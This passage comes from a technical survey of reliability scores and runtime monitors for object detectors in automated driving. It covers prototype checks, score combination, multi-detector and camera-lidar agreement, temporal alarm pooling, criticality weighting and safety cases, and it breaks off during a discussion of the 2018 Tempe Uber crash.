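None of these tests measures how well a score identifies a deer, a lost mattress or an unusual vehicle in front of a car's camera as unknown. The VOS benchmark largely excludes such scenes because its unknown images must not contain objects from the known classes. When BDD100K is the known collection, this rules out any image with a car, a pedestrian or a traffic sign, and most streets with a deer on them also contain at least one of these. Lee and colleagues show a few images with both known and unknown objects in which PLUM flags the unknown object and accepts the known ones, but only as illustrations.

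The results on near and far unknowns suggest that the type of failure would depend on how closely an unknown road object resembles the known classes. An unusual vehicle shares wheels, windows and lights with known vehicles, so the detector will probably draw a box around it, and the prototype check may then accept it as a truck. A mattress resembles no road user and may get no box. A test would therefore have to report missed objects separately from wrongly accepted ones.

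*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses artificial unknown objects for street scenes, and *FindMeIfYouCan* suggests adding artificial objects to a future benchmark. If engineers inserted them into ordinary driving images, the known and unknown objects would share the same camera, street and weather.

Generating such objects is difficult. Isaac-Medina and Breckon created training examples by using the image generator Stable Diffusion to replace objects in PASCAL-VOC images with strange versions of them. The generator sometimes erased small objects, so they replaced only those whose boxes covered more than 2,000 pixels (about 45 by 45). A tyre lying far ahead on the road would be smaller than that. Some replacements still looked like the original class and others were unrecognisable, so a person would have to check each image before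 using it in a test. The generator may also leave traces that a score could detect. Inserting generated cars and pedestrians would put such traces on known objects too.

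## When the detector's confidence and the prototype check disagree

A detector with a prototype check gives each box a confidence score and a measure of how well its feature matches the known classes, and the two can conflict. Faster R-CNN labels the giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96, but PLUM gives it a rank of 0.002, meaning that only about one in 500 known objects in comparable boxes matches the prototypes so poorly. The giraffe is a favourable example, since in tests by Lee and colleagues with the same known classes, PLUM flags 56% of the unknown objects from MS-COCO at an alarm level of 5% and accepts the rest.

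### The four combinations

| Confidence | Prototype match | Most likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | A known object with the right label | A horse in plain view |
| High | Poor | An unknown object, a rare member of the class, or unfamiliar conditions | The giraffe labelled "horse" |
| Low | Good | A known object whose class is hard to determine | A person pushing a bicycle |
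| Low | Poor | A false detection or an unknown object | A plastic bag on a dark road labelled "pedestrian" |

High confidence with a good match is the most reassuring combination, but the detection can still be wrong. One of the zebras labelled "horse" passes PLUM's check, and a picture of a person printed on a bus would probably pass too. A cyclist whom the detector confidently labels "pedestrian" can also get a good rank, because PLUM compares the feature with the nearest class, which may not be the one the detector chose.

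When the confidence is low but the object matches a prototype well, the detector may be splitting its confidence between two known classes. For a person pushing a bicycle, it might give "pedestrian" 0.50 and "cyclist" 0.45. If the training data contain many such people, the object's feature can still lie close to a class mean. The check then suggests that the object is of a known kind, but does not determine which class it belongs to.

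Low confidence and a poor prototype match are both reasons to doubt a detection, but a real pedestrian half hidden behind a van at night can produce both. Published tests provide little evidence about low-confidence detections. Lee and colleagues, for example, evaluated only detections above the usual confidence threshold.

### Rare but genuine members of a class

The detector can be right and confident that someone is a pedestrian even when the prototype check flags the detection. The feature for a wheelchair user describes wheels and a seated body, but the pedestrian prototype was built mostly from examples of people standing or walking. Someone in a dinosaur costume may show neither a face nor legs. A planner that deleted every flagged box would ignore these people.

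An overall false-alarm rate can hide this problem. Suppose one in 500 pedestrians in the reference data uses a wheelchair. The check could flag every one of them and add only 0.2 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, when 5% is allowed. PLUM controls false alarms separately by box size and border contact, but not by a person's appearance. A separate group for wheelchair users would not solve this, because the system would have to recognise the wheelchair before it could choose the group.

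Storing more than one prototype per class can help if the training data contain enough examples, because a cluster of wheelchair users could then have its own mean. A bank of stored features could also work, but if it held only ten wheelchair users and k were 50, the 50th nearest feature would come from someone or something else. In either case, an engineer should collect images of wheelchair users and measure how many the check flags. Lee and colleagues do not report false alarms for such subgroups.

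An appearance that is rare in the training data can also lower the detector's confidence. Both scores would then be wrong about the same person for the same reason.

### Why a second score may add little

The main reason to doubt the value of a prototype check is an argument about shared errors:

1. A second score helps only if it sometimes gives a warning where the first does not.
2. The confidence score and the prototype distance come from the same network and the same image.
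3. A fault in the image or in the layers that both scores use can mislead both.
4. Some errors will therefore escape both scores.

How much this matters depends on the correlation between their failures. Let p be the probability that the confidence score fails to warn of a wrong detection, q the same probability for the prototype check, and ρ the correlation between the two failures. The probability that both fail is

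P(both fail) = pq + ρ √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

Suppose a box is flagged when either score raises an alarm, and each score alone misses 30% of wrong detections. Together they miss 9% if their misses are independent, 19.5% if the correlation ρ between their misses is 0.5, and 30% if they always miss the same detections. Using both scores can also increase false alarms. If each raises false alarms on 5% of correct detections, the combined rate can reach 10%.

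The argument shows that the two scores share some errors, but not that they share most of them. PLUM takes its feature from the last backbone stage, before the layers that Lee and colleagues suspect discard the information that distinguishes unknown objects. An error in those later layers can raise the confidence without affecting the distance. This probably happens with the giraffe, whereas the zebra that passes both scores is a shared error.

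PLUM's benchmark results also show that the prototype check helps even after a fixed confidence threshold has been applied. Every detection in the test had already passed the threshold, yet PLUM still separated known from unknown objects better than the confidence score did. Lee and colleagues do not combine the two scores, so the benefit of using PLUM together with the full confidence value is unknown.

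### ShiftGuard: adding distance to confidence

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested such a combination directly on image classification, using a ResNet-18 network trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 92.9% of the 10,000 test images correctly, leaving 708 errors to find.

The test compares five scores. Confidence is the highest softmax probability. Entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes, and is zero when one class has all of it. The distance score compares the image's feature with the mean of its predicted class, using a separate set of 1,000 images and only those that the network classified correctly:

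distance = √(‖u − c‖² / 512)

Here u is the feature after subtracting the mean from each of its 512 coordinates and dividing by the standard deviation, and c is the class mean on the same scale. This distance is simpler than the Mahalanobis distance because it ignores correlations between coordinates. The other two scores are logistic regressions that predict the probability of an error, one from confidence and entropy and the other from all three measurements. Gogulapati fitted them on another 1,000 images.

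In the next table, AUROC is the percentage chance that a wrong prediction gets a worse score than a correct one. "Accepted" is the share of test images that the score lets through when a certificate based on 1,000 or 250 calibration images limits errors to 5%.

| Score | AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted images | Accepted, 1,000 calibration images | Accepted, 250 calibration images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
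| Confidence | 92.3 | 8 | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| Entropy | 92.3 | 8 | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| Distance | 82.2 | 48 | 62.0% | No certificate |
| Confidence and entropy | 92.4 | 8 | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| All three | 88.1 | 34 | 80.6% | No certificate |

Adding the distance lowered the combined score's AUROC by 4.2 points (95% interval 3.5 to 4.9, reflecting uncertainty from the choice of test images). The rank correlation between distance and confidence was only about 0.39, so the distance contained information that the confidence did not. A second score needs such information to help, but having it is not enough, because the difference can be mostly noise.

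Gogulapati suggests that the fitting method contributed to the loss. Confidence averaged 0.981 with a standard deviation of 0.074, so scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 differ by only 0.13 standard deviations. Such small differences can still indicate which confident predictions are wrong, but a logistic regression adds up standardised inputs, so ordinary variation in distance can easily outweigh them. The results fit this explanation, since the combined score does worst among the most confident images and almost catches up when it accepts 90% of all images. A combination based on ranks would test this explanation directly.

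### What the certificate guarantees

To obtain a certificate, Gogulapati fixed 21 possible thresholds for each score before looking at the calibration labels. Five scores, 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set (250, 500 and 1,000 images) make 315 rules. For each rule, a standard binomial calculation gives an upper bound U on the true error rate among accepted images. All 315 bounds should hold together with at least 95% probability, so each one may fail with a probability of at most 0.05/315, or about 0.016%. If a rule accepts m calibration images without a single error, the bound is

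U = 1 − (0.05/315)^(1/m)

Errors among the accepted calibration images raise the bound U. The chosen entropy rule accepted 846 of 1,000 calibration images, of which 15 were wrong. The observed error rate was 1.8%, but U was 4.0%, just below the 5% target. On the test images, the same rule had an error rate of 2.05%.

The formula explains why distance failed with 250 images. To get U below 5%, a rule must accept at least 171 images without an error. When the distance score accepts 70% of the test images, 2.2% of the accepted images are errors, so 171 accepted images would contain about four errors on average. With entropy they would contain about one, so its certificate with 250 images also depended partly on luck.

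The guarantee holds only if the calibration images and future images are drawn independently from the same source, and Gogulapati ran no tests with fog, noise or other changed conditions. It covers the average error rate, not the error rate for each individual image. The comparison uses one training run of one network, so another run could change the result, as could a better distance measure.

### What carries over to detectors

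ShiftGuard measures errors among known classes, such as a cat labelled "dog", while PLUM's benchmark measures whether an object belongs to any known class. A prototype distance can be poor at the first task and good at the second. Gogulapati uses the 512 features just before classification, which the network also uses to compute its confidence. PLUM's feature comes from earlier in the network, so it may share fewer errors with the confidence.

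The certificate would also be harder to obtain for a detector. Boxes in the same image depend on one another, so 1,000 boxes from 100 street scenes provide less evidence than 1,000 independent images. Engineers would have to annotate the detections and choose the IoU at which a box counts as correct. The guarantee would still not cover missed objects.

A second score should have to improve on confidence alone in a test with real errors. An engineer can take all detections with confidence between 0.9 and 1 and test whether the prototype score separates the correct ones from the wrong ones. If it does not, the prototype check adds little where a warning would be most useful.

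### Altered copies, concepts and rules

Other kinds of evidence depend less on the detector's original output. The simplest method runs the same network on slightly altered copies of the image. In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) make nine copies with small changes in brightness, contrast, colour, blur, noise or sharpness. None of these changes moves an object, so a stable detector should place its boxes in the same positions each time.

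For every pair of copies, their method matches boxes one to one, keeps matches with an IoU above 0.5 and averages their IoUs. The final score is the mean over all pairs. Suppose there are three copies, and so three pairs. The first pair has two matches with IoUs of 0.56 and 0.60, which average 0.58. The second has one match at 0.59. The third has an overlap of 0.47, which counts as zero because it is below 0.5. The score is (0.58 + 0.59 + 0)/3 = 0.39.

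The score applies to a whole image and ignores class labels. If the detector draws the same box around a giraffe in all nine copies of the image, agreement is high whether the label is "horse" or "giraffe". Manoharan and colleagues give a simplified model in which the detector is right with probability p on each copy, independently of the others. Two copies then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.82 for both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, because consistent failure counts as agreement. Their actual score avoids one form of this problem by giving a pair of copies zero when neither has any boxes, but this also gives an image of an empty road the lowest possible score.

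Manoharan and colleagues mainly use the score to judge which of two detectors works better on an image. Of 1,000 driving images from KITTI, they counted only the 130 where both the score and F1, an accuracy measure that requires annotations, showed a large enough difference between the detectors. The two measures agreed on 95% of these. For another pair of detectors, they agreed on 73% of 217 images. Nine runs of the detector took about 265 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, so the method is better suited to analysing recorded drives than to checks while driving.

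A concept model checks a detection with a separate network. In 2023, Keser and colleagues proposed one such check, which applies the model to the image crop inside the detection's box. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) describe these methods as verifying predictions against concepts that people can understand. For a box labelled "pedestrian", these might include a head, arms and legs. The model has its own weights, so it won't necessarily repeat the detector's mistakes, but it still depends on the same camera image and box.

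Researchers have also developed rule-based trustworthiness scores for the YOLOv5 detector, which check detections against explicit conditions. A rule might require a visible face or leg in each box labelled "person". People can inspect and correct such a rule more easily than a distance in 2,048 dimensions. The rule can still fail, since a person pictured in a bus advertisement satisfies it, and a blanket may cover a wheelchair user's legs.

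### Several detectors

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested whether several detectors give independent results on the same image, using 2,000 images from the driving simulator CARLA. They define coverage as the share of objects on which at least one detector is right, and certainty as the share on which all are right. False detections also count as objects, and a detector is right about one if it does not report it.

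Their figures can be used to test whether two detectors' errors are independent. For two detectors, 1 − coverage is the share of objects that both get wrong, and 1 − certainty is the share that at least one gets wrong. These two shares add up to the sum of the detectors' individual error rates. If the errors were independent, the share that both get wrong would be the product of the individual rates, which cannot exceed the square of half their sum. The last column of the table gives this maximum. All values are percentages.

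| Pair | Coverage | Certainty | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 84.5 | 75.0 | 15.6 | 4.1 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 90.4 | 72.6 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| FCOS and SSD | 92.9 | 67.8 | 7.1 | 3.9 |

The two YOLO models share almost four times as many errors as would be expected if their errors were independent. Detectors with different designs share fewer, but even FCOS and SSD share nearly twice the expected number. A likely reason is that small or hidden objects are hard for every detector.

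Coverage is also only an upper limit on what the detectors could achieve if their boxes were combined perfectly, and combining them is a separate problem. A majority vote among four detectors reached an mAP of 60.9, compared with 58.8 for RetinaNet, the best single detector. Adding a fifth detector lowered the result to 55.9.

Disagreement between detectors about a label can help reveal an unknown object. The detectors that labelled a giraffe "cow", "sheep", "dog" or "horse" were all wrong, but a monitor that compared their labels would detect the conflict.

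### Camera and lidar

A lidar, or laser scanner, supplies its own light, so darkness affects it differently from a camera. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset. For each of 187,544 annotated objects, they recorded whether each detector found it. The last column below, calculated from the other columns, is the share that both would miss if their misses were independent. All values are percentages.

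| Object | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Neither if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 52.1 | 5.3 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 12.1 |
| Truck | 46.5 | 2.9 | 24.2 | 26.4 | 14.8 |
| Pedestrian | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 | 29.4 |
| Traffic cone | 30.2 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 38.7 | 29.4 |

Even detectors that use different sensors miss the same objects more often than they would by chance. Distance explains part of this, since both detectors miss 5% of objects within 10 metres and 58% of those beyond 50 metres.

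The meaning of a disagreement depends on the class. About a third of the pedestrians that the camera detector finds have no matching lidar detection, compared with 6% of the trucks. A monitor that rejected every camera detection without lidar support would discard many real pedestrians. A "truck" without lidar support is much more suspicious.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the number of missed people. A detection counts only if its box, viewed from above, overlaps the annotated box with an IoU of at least 0.3. A square box 70 centimetres wide that is placed 40 centimetres too far away has an IoU of 0.27, so the pedestrian counts as missed. Cameras estimate distance less precisely than lidars, so some of the camera's misses may be people it detected but placed at the wrong distance. Cao and colleagues also start from annotated objects and do not measure how often lidar could be used to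 identify a false camera detection, such as the person on the bus.

### Objects without a box

If the detector reports no box for a pedestrian, neither a prototype check nor a concept model that works on image crops has anything to score. A second detector or a lidar can find the pedestrian independently. A monitor that takes the whole image as input can also estimate whether the detector has missed someone.

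*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) proposes a monitor of this kind, called KGFP, for the YOLOv8 detector. It compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a separate network trained on unlabeled images. Both networks stay frozen. A smaller trained network turns each set of features into a vector of 64 numbers, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is the safety score.

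Zimmermann and colleagues label a training image unsafe if the detector misses any annotated person. Training pushes the two vectors together for safe images and apart for unsafe ones. The monitor therefore learns from actual failures, unlike a prototype check, which learns only what known objects look like. Zimmermann and colleagues then choose a threshold that rejects 5% of the safe images in a validation set. The table shows person recall, the percentage of annotated people the detector finds, among the images each monitor accepts.

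| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Sketches | Average of six changed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 24.9 | 29.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| Network trained on DINO features only | 69.1 | 65.2 | 26.3 | 30.0 |
| KGFP | 84.5 | 71.4 | 29.5 | 34.2 |

On ordinary photographs, KGFP raises recall from 64.3% to 84.5% by removing images in which it predicts a miss. The detector finds no additional people, and those in the removed images still need some other form of protection. Zimmermann and colleagues do not state what share of all images KGFP rejects. The monitor may work partly by rejecting crowded images, which are more likely to contain at least one missed person. Comparing it with a rule that rejects images with many detected people would show how much of the gain comes from rejecting crowds.

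The nearest-neighbour result shows that novelty has little to do with missed people in familiar images. The feature distance predicted unsafe images with an AUROC of 54.3, close to chance, compared with 92.9 for KGFP. Much of this gap probably comes from KGFP's training on labelled failures. The choice of features also matters, since KGFP uses both the detector's features and DINO's, and a network trained on the same labels with only DINO's features did much worse. No variant in the comparison uses only the detector's features with these labels, so it is unclear how much DINO adds.

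KGFP is much less effective in new visual settings. It raises recall by 5 points in bad weather and does worse than nearest neighbours on sketches. Zimmermann and colleagues' results give an average recall of 34.2% in new visual settings, although their conclusion says that KGFP still reaches 85%. Running DINO alongside the detector also takes considerable extra computing time, which they did not measure.

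Layer feature attention (LFA), Keser and Knoll's method, does not need a second large network. It averages the output of each of the detector's four backbone stages over the whole image. A small network then learns how much weight to give each stage and predicts whether the detector has missed at least one object. The next table compares LFA with a monitor that uses only the detector's confidence scores and one that uses only the last backbone stage. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the percentage of frames with missed objects that the monitor failed to flag.

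| Detector and data | Confidence | Last stage | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 85.4 / 18.1 | 89.1 / 6.0 | 91.2 / 21.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 73.5 / 31.3 | 79.3 / 19.9 | 84.2 / 19.9 |
| DETR, BDD100K | 79.8 / 41.9 | 77.4 / 33.3 | 80.5 / 13.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 70.1 / 16.5 | 69.7 / 4.2 | 71.6 / 3.1 |

LFA has the highest AUROC in every row, but with DETR on KITTI it fails to flag 21% of the frames with missed objects, more than three times as many as the monitor that uses only the last stage. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, engineers should compare monitors at the single threshold the vehicle will use.

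The low miss rate for Faster R-CNN on BDD100K comes with many false alarms. The published F1 score implies that about three in ten flagged frames contained no missed object. Even a correct alarm does not show where the missed object is, or whether it is a distant parked car or a child in front of the vehicle.

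## What engineers do with the scores

Engineers can use reliability scores offline to decide which recorded detections people should review. On the road, a runtime monitor can pass the scores to the software that tracks objects and plans the vehicle's path. Scores can also serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A score that works well offline may be useless in traffic, because a false alarm that takes an annotator a few seconds to review can cause needless braking on the road.

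### Choosing recordings for review

A detector that reports 20 boxes per frame at 10 frames per second produces 720,000 detections in an hour of driving, far more than people can check. Sorting them by reliability score lets annotators start with the most doubtful ones.

Even a mediocre score saves annotators a lot of work. In the earlier example of 100 unknown objects among 10,000 detections, annotators who review the 555 flagged detections find 60 unknown objects, while 555 randomly chosen detections would contain about 6. They can then correct labels, define a new class such as "e-scooter rider", or ask for more recordings of wheelchair users. Because successive frames show nearly the same scene, they usually need to review only one or two boxes per object.

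Annotators also need a random sample of boxes, because otherwise they would never see the 40 unknown objects that pass the check. Errors are more common among flagged boxes than among boxes from ordinary driving, so recalibrating on flagged boxes alone would make the probabilities too low.

Engineers can keep looking for new data while a vehicle drives. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023), a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, suggests running the check in shadow mode, where the software processes live sensor data but does not control the vehicle. Engineers can then use scenes far from the training data as new test cases.

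### From single flags to alarms about objects

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the same detector produces 20 × 10 × 0.05 = 10 false flags per second, and no vehicle can brake for each one. A stricter alarm level does not solve the problem. One false flag per hour would require a level of 1 in 720,000, which a conformal rank can reach only with about 720,000 reference detections in every group. At that level, the check would probably also accept nearly all unknown objects.

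A monitor can instead pool the flags for each object. A tracker links detections of the same object in successive frames into a track, and the monitor raises an alarm if it has flagged at least m of the last n detections in the track. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) applies this rule to a different problem, checking whether a driving model's planned path matches its stated reasoning. It also describes a rule that gives recent flags more weight:

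alarm if w₀y₀ + w₁y₁ + … + w₄y₄ ≥ ½ (w₀ + w₁ + … + w₄)

Here y₀ is 1 if the monitor flagged the latest step and 0 otherwise, y₁ does the same for the step before, and so on. With weights of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, half the total is 1.5. Flags in the two latest steps add up to 1.8 and raise an alarm, but flags in the three oldest add up to 1.2, which is too low to raise one.

If errors in successive frames were independent, pooling would almost eliminate false alarms. A known object with a 5% chance of being flagged in each frame would have a 1.6-in-a-billion chance of being flagged in at least eight of ten frames. Even if the monitor ran this test on every box in every frame, it would raise less than one false alarm per 800 hours.

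But the frames are not independent. A pedestrian who looks unusual because of a costume, fog or a van in the way will usually still look unusual a tenth of a second later. Suppose 4% of known objects look unusual and the check flags them in 90% of frames, while it flags all others in 1.5% of frames. The overall rate is still 5%. With the eight-in-ten rule, the monitor raises a false alarm for about 3.7% of known objects, because pooling removes the brief, random flags but keeps nearly all the persistent ones. If 20 known objects are in view, an average of 0.7 are under a false alarm at any moment.

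A standard formula expresses the loss of information. If every two of n scores have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scores. Ten frames with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 1.2 independent frames. In practice, the correlation falls as frames lie further apart, so a longer track adds more information than this formula suggests.

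*TRIM* (2026), a monitor for 3D detectors that uses activation statistics from several frames, shows that the benefit of using more frames can be small. At a threshold that catches 95% of its target failures, using eight frames instead of one lowered the false-alarm rate from 82.6% to 77.4%. The best version still had a 50% false-alarm rate when it caught 80% of failures. *TRIM* does not use class prototypes, so these rates may not apply to a prototype check, but successive frames would be just as similar to each other.

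Calibrating whole tracks is more reliable. An engineer could compute one score per track, such as the median over its first ten frames, and rank it among the scores of known reference tracks. The reference data would then already include pedestrians who look unusual in frame after frame, and the 5% limit would apply to objects instead of frames. If one new known object came into view every second, the monitor would raise 180 false alarms per hour, or three per minute, instead of 36,000 false flags per hour. Waiting for ten frames takes a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. An object that the detector misses entirely has no track, so catching it requires one of the monitors for missed objects described earlier.

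### Weighting by consequence

Many of the remaining alarms concern objects that cannot affect the vehicle. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, propose a model of how critical each object is. It uses the object's distance d, the closest distance r at which it will pass if both keep their speed and direction, and the time t until that moment. The object's heading affects r and t. Each quantity gives a value between 0 and 1:

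κ_d = max(0, 1 − (d/D)²)

κ_r = max(0, 1 − (r/R)²)

κ_t = max(0, 1 − (t/T)²)

D, R and T are limits beyond which the quantity no longer matters. The overall criticality is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

With limits of 20 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, a car 16 metres away that will pass at a distance of 12 metres in 4 seconds gets values of 0.36, 0.64 and 0.75, which give a κ of 0.94. A car at the same distance that is driving away has a κ of only 0.36, because the model sets κ_r and κ_t to zero. The model separates harmless from relevant objects better than it separates degrees of danger, since a car on a direct collision course gets 1, hardly more than the car that will pass 12 metres away.

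Ceccarelli and Montecchi use κ to evaluate detectors. Missing a critical object lowers the weighted recall more than missing a harmless one, and a false detection close to the vehicle's path lowers the weighted precision more than a distant one. They compared nine 3D detectors on cars in nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of the limits. Their ranking differed from the ranking by ordinary average precision in 567 combinations when a detection had to lie within 0.5 metres of the real car, and in 1,425 when the tolerance was 4 metres.

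These counts make the differences between detectors seem larger than they are. With the limits from the example and a tolerance of 0.5 metres, the best two detectors swap places, but their weighted scores are 0.7903 and 0.7895. The choice of measure can change which of two similar detectors ranks first, but this result gives little reason to think that choosing by ordinary average precision leads to a much more dangerous detector.

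A runtime monitor could use κ to decide which alarms matter, although it would have to estimate distance and speed from the detector's own output. If the box is badly placed, κ will be wrong too. When the speed is unknown, Ceccarelli and Montecchi set κ_r and κ_t to 1, which treats the object as highly critical.

The planner should also account for the harm each possible mistake would do. If ignoring a real object is H times as harmful as braking for a false one, braking causes less expected harm when the probability p that the object is real exceeds 1/(1 + H). For a pedestrian directly ahead, H might be 100, so the vehicle should brake even if p is 2%. For a parked car beside the lane, H might be 1, and the threshold would be 50%. Here p must be a calibrated probability, so a conformal rank can't be used in its place.

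### How much output to reject

Rejecting doubtful output makes the rest more accurate but leaves less of it. Henriksson calls this the risk-coverage trade-off. Coverage is the share of the output the system keeps, and risk measures the error in that share. He tested it on a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes, so he measured risk as 1 − IoU between the predicted and annotated areas. He chose which pixels to reject by Mahalanobis distance to class means, which makes the method a prototype check on pixels.

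On street scenes from Cityscapes, the risk was about 0.12 with full coverage. Rejecting roughly a quarter of the pixels halved it to 0.06. Henriksson then compares the curve with requirements that a safety engineer might set. An IoU of at least 95% means a risk of at most 0.05, which the network only reaches when coverage falls to 62%. That still meets another possible requirement, a coverage of at least 50%. No threshold achieves an IoU of 98%, so the engineers would have to train the network further, relax the requirement or restrict the conditions in which the vehicle may drive.

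The trade-off gives machine-learning and safety engineers a common quantity to negotiate over. The figures are probably too favourable because they come from the network's training images. In some of Henriksson's other experiments, rejecting output increased the risk, which he attributes to unfamiliar scenes and overfitting. An average also doesn't show which pixels the check rejects. If the rejected 38% included most pedestrians, the vehicle would be dangerous even though the network met both requirements.

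Another of Henriksson's example requirements is that in 99% of ten-frame sequences, the IoU may fall below 80% in at most two frames. He could not test it because the dataset is not annotated at a high enough frame rate. This may be the most useful requirement for a planner because it directly limits persistent errors and does not assume that frames are independent.

### Evidence that changes during operation

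Tests before release support claims in the safety case, such as "the detector finds construction cones". Such a claim can become doubtful later, for example when a road authority introduces a new type of cone. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) propose updating the confidence in a claim during operation.

Subjective logic describes confidence in a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. After r observations that support the claim and s that contradict it, they are

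b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

In tests before release, the cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These counts give b = 0.956, d = 0.043 and u = 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then increase u by hand because the test images may not represent the road well.

During operation, a monitor examines windows of ten frames. A frame counts against the claim if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. If two frames in a window count against the claim, adding all ten to the test results would lower the belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty that moves belief directly to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from the latest window. In their simulation, belief in the claim fell promptly when cones hid one another and the detector missed several, then recovered slowly.

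The penalty makes the method responsive, but the resulting numbers are no longer ordinary probabilities. The method also treats successive windows as independent, an assumption Herd and Heinemann plan to change. It treats frames within a window the same way. Ten good frames reduce u to 0.17, but if they carry only as much information as 1.2 independent frames, u should be about 0.62.

Their monitor can identify which cones the detector missed because the simulator supplies the true positions. On the road it would need a substitute, which could be the share of familiar-looking traffic that a prototype check flags. If a check with a nominal rate of 5% flags 25% of all tracks for several minutes, the reference data probably no longer match the road. A fleet operator could then restrict the system to other routes or conditions while engineers collect new data. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting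 only when a drop in confidence persists, so the system doesn't switch back and forth.

### Prototypes of driving conditions

The prototypes of Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, describe driving conditions instead of objects. One of them might be "clear weather, city street, daytime" with a typical image contrast. The monitor compares the current conditions o with each prototype p and computes a degree of membership:

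μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖²/σ²)

The spread of the group, σ, determines how quickly membership falls with distance. Each prototype has a learned rule that predicts whether the detector will miss objects in the conditions that prototype represents. The monitor is called fuzzy because membership is gradual rather than yes or no.

Salvi and colleagues trained it on the results of a YOLOv5 detector on 6,127 BDD100K images. It found ten groups of conditions and linked two of them, dark city streets at night and city streets under an overcast sky, to unreliable detection. People can read these rules and exclude such conditions from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself. About 87% of the validation images remained inside the domain.

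They then tested the monitor on the remaining images. The table gives the results as percentages of all images. A "needless alarm" is an alarm on an image without an error.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors not caught | Needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2 | 19.4 | 23.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5 | 29.0 | 20.8 |
| Decision tree | 19.3 | 22.1 | 20.6 |
| Neural network | 3.3 | 44.2 | 5.0 |
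| Fuzzy | 1.8 | 39.7 | 1.4 |

The table contradicts Salvi and colleagues' claim that their fuzzy monitor increases safety more than other monitors. It rarely disturbs the vehicle because it rarely raises an alarm, and it catches only about 4% of the errors. It caught none of the errors that could lead to a collision with a stopped car, but only about 11 images contained such an error, so that comparison is very noisy. The table's first two columns should also add up to the same error rate in every row, but the sums range from 40% to 47%. The readable rules are useful for defining the domain, but these results do not support using the monitor for protection on the road.

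Their safety case also shows how much depends on errors over time. It assumes that a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h meets a stopped car every 500 metres and crashes whenever the detector misses one. With a miss rate of 23%, this gives an upper bound of 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about 18 per hour, far too high to support a claim of safety. The bound is high because it ignores the tracker, which in their example keeps an object through eight missed frames and loses it at the ninth. Five more misses then lead to a crash. If misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be about one in a billion. The true value must lie between these extremes, and finding it requires annotated video.

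### On a research vehicle

Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*, show that some reliability information takes little enough computation to produce while driving. They extended a transformer detector that combines lidar and camera data so that it also estimates the uncertainty of each 3D box's position and orientation. A logistic fit converts the class score into a probability, and attention weights indicate which parts of the input the detector used.

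They evaluated the full version on nuScenes. The logistic fit lowered the D-ECE from 11.6% to 1.0% without changing the accuracy. To test the explanations, they erased the parts of the input with the highest attention first and measured how fast the detection score fell. Averaged over all amounts of erased input, the score was 12.2 out of 100, compared with 52.2 when they erased parts at random. The attention weights therefore mark input that the detector needs, but they do not show whether a particular detection is correct.

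The version in the vehicle uses only two front-facing lidars. On a powerful desktop graphics card, it takes 24.4 milliseconds per frame on average and at most 28.8 milliseconds for 99% of frames, well within the 100 milliseconds between frames at 10 frames per second. A display shows the operator in the car the boxes, their uncertainty and the attention maps. Beemelmanns and colleagues recalibrated this version on their own recordings but publish no calibration error for it. They also do not test whether the display helps the operator react correctly or whether a planner drives more safely with the uncertainties.

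The system, the cone monitor and the fuzzy monitor don't use class prototypes. The fuzzy monitor's prototypes represent driving conditions instead. These implementations are therefore not examples of a check based on class prototypes on a deployed vehicle, and they don't show whether any manufacturer uses one.

### What a low score should have triggered in Tempe

In the fatal Uber crash of 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, the vehicle's system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), citing the NTSB, reports that the classification changed several times. The system tracked her until the crash but never predicted her path correctly.

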